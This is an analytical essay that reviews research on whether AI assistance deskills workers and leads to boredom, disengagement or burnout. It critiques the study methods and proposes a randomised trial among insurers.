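Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) ran four experiments, with about 3,500 participants in total, to test how people feel when they go back to working without AI. The tasks included drafting an email and writing a performance review for a subordinate (Braun 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while the rest did both without it. ChatGPT improved the first piece of work, but when its users moved on to the solo task, their intrinsic motivation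 (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

Percentage changes in rating-scale scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the starting average. If motivation averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would be 0.55 points. If boredom averaged 2.5, a 20% rise would be 0.5 points, so the larger percentage could be the smaller change in points. If the standard deviation were 1.3 points, both changes would be about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

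A bigger problem for the deskilling argument is that people got bored during the solo task, when they were using all their own skills again. If deskilling caused the boredom, the AI-assisted task should have been the dull one. Writing an email without help may feel slow just after ChatGPT has written one. Similarly, people in the trials by Liu and colleagues gave up sooner once their AI help stopped. According to Braun, the researchers think people felt less in charge of work they did with AI and so less connected to it. Their advice that employers rotate staff between AI-assisted and solo tasks is odd, because it would create more of the switches after which motivation fell.

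Short online experiments are weak evidence about what happens over a career. The participants had not spent years learning to write emails, and their reputations didn't depend on the result. They also had no time to get used to the tool or find something more interesting to do. Burnout is chronic by definition, so an experiment of an hour or so can't produce it.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, looked at how people feel while they are using AI. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and then, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

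- ChatGPT did everything and the student only approved or rejected its output
- the student came up with the idea and outline, and ChatGPT wrote and edited the text
- the student and ChatGPT worked together throughout

The students who only gave approval were less satisfied than the others and expressed less pride in their stories. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". All three groups took about the same time, so a faster pace can't explain the difference.

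This is closer to a test of deskilling, but the result is fragile. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared each group's change in satisfaction since the first story, the differences between groups could have been due to chance. Students who only gave approval weren't clearly less satisfied than they had been when writing alone, though they found the process less flexible. The rules were also stricter than in most jobs, since these students weren't allowed to suggest ideas.

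### What happens to people whose skills go unused?

Many people had more skill than their job needed long before AI, and researchers have followed some of them for years. Koopmans, van den Tooren and Preenen (2025), in *Long-term effects of on-the-job skills (mis)match*, used a Dutch survey that questioned the same employees every year from 2015 to 2021. From 2015 to 2018, 1,074 of these employees consistently said they had more knowledge and skills than their job required, and 3,124 consistently reported a good match. The researchers compared how the two groups felt over the next three years, adjusting for how they had felt in 2015.

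Their results are standardised coefficients, which look small for yes-or-no variables. For example, the coefficient for overqualification and job satisfaction one year later was −0.074. About 20% of the sample was overqualified, so the overqualification variable has an SD of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Dividing −0.074 by 0.4 puts overqualified workers' job satisfaction 0.19 SD below that of people whose answers had changed over the years. The same calculation puts well-matched workers 0.08 SD above that group, so the gap between overqualified and well-matched workers was 0.27 SD.

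The table applies this method to three outcomes. The figures are approximate, because some people had dropped out by the later surveys.

| Gap between overqualified and well-matched workers | Burnout | Engagement | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −0.01 SD | −0.11 SD | −0.27 SD |
| 2020 | +0.04 SD | −0.06 SD | −0.16 SD |
| 2021 | +0.01 SD | −0.06 SD | −0.09 SD |

Four years of unused skills had practically no effect on later burnout. Overqualified workers were a little less engaged and somewhat less satisfied, but these gaps shrank, perhaps partly because the last two surveys took place during the pandemic. None of the paper's three estimates for burnout was statistically significant, although its abstract mentions a relation between overqualification and burnout.

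The burnout scale limits this conclusion because it could easily miss someone who had become cynical without being tired. Its sample item is about feeling "emotionally drained", and Koopmans and colleagues interpret the result in terms of exhaustion.

Most overqualified people also never had their jobs deskilled. They may have taken an undemanding job because it was close to home, knowing what to expect. A better group to study would be the 1,232 people who stayed in the same job but went from having the right skills for it to having more than it needed. The researchers counted them but didn't report their later burnout separately. Even some of these people will have outgrown a job that stayed the same.

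Having too little skill looked much worse. By the same calculation, workers who had consistently lacked the skills they needed had about 0.8 SD more burnout in 2019 than well-matched workers. There were at most 47 of them, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the result is a reason to worry about people who use AI to take on work they couldn't do or check alone.

Earlier studies of overqualification disagree. Several that surveyed people only once found more burnout among overqualified workers, while reviews of the wider research found inconsistent effects on health and satisfaction. Koopmans and colleagues also cite an article arguing that disliking a job leads people to feel overqualified for it, rather than the reverse.

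### Does boredom make people ill?

If unused skills harm people, boredom is a likely reason. *Job boredom as an antecedent of four states of mental health* (Li, Kaltiainen and Hakanen, 2024) surveyed 513 Finnish workers aged 23 to 34 in 2021 and again in 2022. People who were more bored at work in 2021 had larger increases in anxiety (a standardised coefficient of 0.24) and depressive symptoms (0.16) over the year. They also had larger declines in positive functioning (−0.28), which includes feeling competent and having a purpose in life.

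The study was too small to show whether boredom comes first. None of the reverse effects was statistically significant, but the estimate for depressive symptoms leading to boredom was 0.13, almost as large as the 0.16 for boredom leading to depressive symptoms. Only 15% of those invited answered the first survey, and fewer than half of the people who agreed to a second one completed it.

Boredom also seems to be connected with burnout, although people usually think of the two as opposites. In a study of 1,730 employees, Harju, van Hootegem and de Witte (*Bored or burning out?*, 2022) found that boredom predicted later burnout, and vice versa. Harju, Seppälä and Hakanen (*Bored and exhausted?*) likewise note that bored workers tend to be more exhausted.

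Workers can reduce their own boredom, however. Wilmar Schaufeli's *New publication on boredom and work engagement* summarises a three-year study of 1,630 highly educated Finns, in which people who looked for new challenges at work became less bored and more engaged. Someone whose job gets easier may therefore use the time this frees to make the job interesting again, if their employer lets them keep that time.

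### What do people say about losing their craft?

Programmers were among the first skilled workers whose daily tasks AI greatly changed. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with its AI model, Claude. They disagreed sharply about whether they missed writing code. One, who had programmed for 25 years, called feeling competent at it "a core part of my professional satisfaction". Another said that spending the day prompting Claude was "not very fun or fulfilling". A third person had expected to feel bored or scared but was excited instead, and realized they had enjoyed the results rather than the coding.

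The same change in tasks took away what some engineers liked most about the job and gave others more of what they wanted. Average engagement in a survey could therefore stay the same even if a sizeable minority became miserable.

Several engineers described losing skills without minding. One said they were "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but no longer needed those skills. Others minded losing contact with colleagues more than losing the craft. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, even though the junior staff learned faster from Claude.

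These engineers also had a lot of choice about what to give Claude. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with it, and they mostly kept high-level design for themselves. But they expected to change what they kept as the models improved, and the models have improved a great deal since. Their answers weren't anonymous, their employer sells the tool, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part. Anthropic didn't report any measure of burnout.

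There is less evidence on illustrators and translators. Anthropic also had Claude interview 1,250 professionals, 125 of them in creative jobs, and reports that people were mostly positive about AI's role in their work, but that summary covers the whole sample. Illustrators may have more to lose than most, because Ranjit and colleagues found that the exposed tasks in arts jobs scored high for new ideas, happiness and freedom, although a language model supplied most of those ratings. Many illustrators and translators are also freelancers. If a client sends a translator machine-written drafts to correct at a lower rate, the translator loses income as well as the pleasure of writing, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two in an interview.

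Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed eight IT workers, eight doctors and eight restaurant and bar workers in early 2024 about what they expected from working with AI in future. Eighteen of the 24 thought their work would still be meaningful. Of the other six, three feared that AI would take over their role and three already found their job dull and expected it to stay that way. When participants talked about meaning in general, nobody described staying in an interesting job as it became empty. The IT workers and doctors worried more about recognition, because outsiders might assume that AI did most of their work. Waiters and bartenders thought working with AI would raise their status.

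These are guesses about an AI that each person imagined, and few of the doctors or restaurant staff had used AI at work. They show what people feared in 2024, which may not happen.

### Why the pace of work matters

A job that gets easier loses resources, such as the chance to use skills and make decisions, but its demands stay the same or fall. The job demands-resources model therefore predicts that the worker will lose interest but not become exhausted. The Dutch results fit this prediction, since engagement was slightly lower and burnout was no higher.

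The prediction changes if the employer also speeds up the work. Suppose the insurance claims handler used to decide 20 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. Software now recommends a decision on each claim, and the handler confirms it in eight minutes. If the quota stays at 20, the handler has more than five spare hours and may be bored. If the quota rises to 60, the handler has no spare time and makes three times as many decisions, with less say over each. In Karasek's terms, the same software makes the job passive with the first quota and high-strain with the second.

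Harju and colleagues found that a heavier workload predicted later burnout but not later boredom. Red tape predicted both, which is worrying if confirming the software's decisions comes to feel like filling in forms. Employers may also reduce workers' control while increasing the pressure on them. In *Impact of just-in-time on job content, employee attitudes and well-being*, Jackson and Martin followed workers through the introduction of just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only when needed. The workers lost control over the timing of their work and came under more pressure to produce.

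People can also burn out when AI takes over the easy tasks and leaves the skilled ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Waardenburg on a customer-service team whose simple queries went to an automated system. Staff found more meaning in the emotional support they gave the remaining customers, but they missed the easy queries, which had given them a break. So a rise in burnout after automation doesn't show that anyone lost skilled work.

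### Problems with testing the chain

Researchers often test a chain like this with mediation analysis. They estimate how much the technology changes a middle step, such as feeling competent, and how strongly that step is associated with the outcome, then multiply the two estimates. Suppose a randomised trial finds that software lowers workers' sense of competence by 0.30 SD, and that people who feel one SD less competent report 0.40 SD more burnout. The estimated increase in burnout through this lower sense of competence is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 SD.

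Only the 0.30 comes from random assignment. The 0.40 is a correlation between feeling incompetent and burnout. If half of that correlation exists because burned-out people judge themselves harshly, the true effect is 0.06 SD (0.30 × 0.20). There is good reason to suspect that burnout affects people's judgments in this way. *A longitudinal path analysis of the reciprocal and cyclical relationships* found that burnout predicted higher job demands later (a coefficient of 0.12), probably because exhausted people found the same demands harder to cope with. Harju and colleagues found that burnout also predicted higher workload and more red tape later.

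The definitions also overlap. A sense of being ineffective is one of the three parts of burnout, so a worker who feels less competent will score higher on burnout almost automatically. Meaning and engagement overlap in a similar way. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, for example, attributes the link between working with AI and engagement partly to meaningful work and to confidence in one's creativity. But enthusiastic employees would probably rate their engagement, the meaning of their work and their creativity highly whether or not they used AI.

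Surveys can miss some or all of the harm if the affected workers quit. If a firm deskills 100 jobs and 20 of the workers become less engaged by 1 SD, the average fall is 0.20 SD. If half of those 20 leave before the next survey, the average fall among the remaining 90 workers is 0.11 SD. The Dutch study probably has this problem, because it included only people who had stayed in the same job for four years.

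Overqualified workers in that study were also more likely to be out of work in 2020 (9.4%, compared with 6.7% of well-matched workers). This may reflect their ages rather than a decision to give up on work, because those out of work included retirees and students, and the overqualified group had more people under 25 and over 65.

### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would vary the skill a job requires separately from the pace of work. Several insurers about to introduce claims software could randomly assign teams to five groups. The last column shows the results expected if losing skilled work causes disengagement, but causes burnout only when the work also speeds up.

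| What the software does | Daily quota | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the judgements | Unchanged | Less engagement, no more exhaustion |
| Makes the judgements | Higher | Less engagement, much more exhaustion |
| Does the paperwork | Unchanged | Less exhaustion |
| Does the paperwork | Higher | Slightly more exhaustion |
| Nothing yet | Unchanged | None |

If exhaustion rose equally in both groups with higher quotas, the cause would be workload rather than lost skill. Many employers raise quotas after buying such software, so the insurers wouldn't have to raise any just for the study. The researchers could randomly choose which teams kept the old quota. Every group would need a guarantee of no layoffs during the study, so that fear of job loss didn't distort the results.

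The researchers would record how many decisions each person made without the software, since people's own descriptions of their work may depend on their mood. They would score exhaustion, cynicism and ineffectiveness separately, and also measure engagement, boredom, meaningfulness and depressive symptoms. Each year they would test people without the software to see whether they had lost skill themselves. They would also count resignations and sick leave as outcomes, and keep surveying people who left.

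A study seems to need at least two years, with surveys before the automation is announced, just before it is installed and every four months afterwards. Over two years, the novelty should wear off and chronic exhaustion would have time to develop.

The study would have to be large to answer its key question, whether a higher quota does more harm when the software makes the judgements than when it does the paperwork. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between those two effects, each group needs 4 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 784 people. That number might rise by 45% because members of a team tend to resemble one another, and adjusting for people's earlier scores might then lower it by 36%. If a fifth of the participants also stopped answering, the study would need about 910 people in each group, or roughly 4,500 in all.

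The same study could test, without mediation analysis, whether losing skilled work causes disengagement. After two years, the insurers could give the difficult claims back to a random half of the teams that had lost them, keep the quotas unchanged, and survey everyone for another six months. If losing skilled work had caused the disengagement, those teams should recover more than the other half, unless they had forgotten how to decide claims by then.
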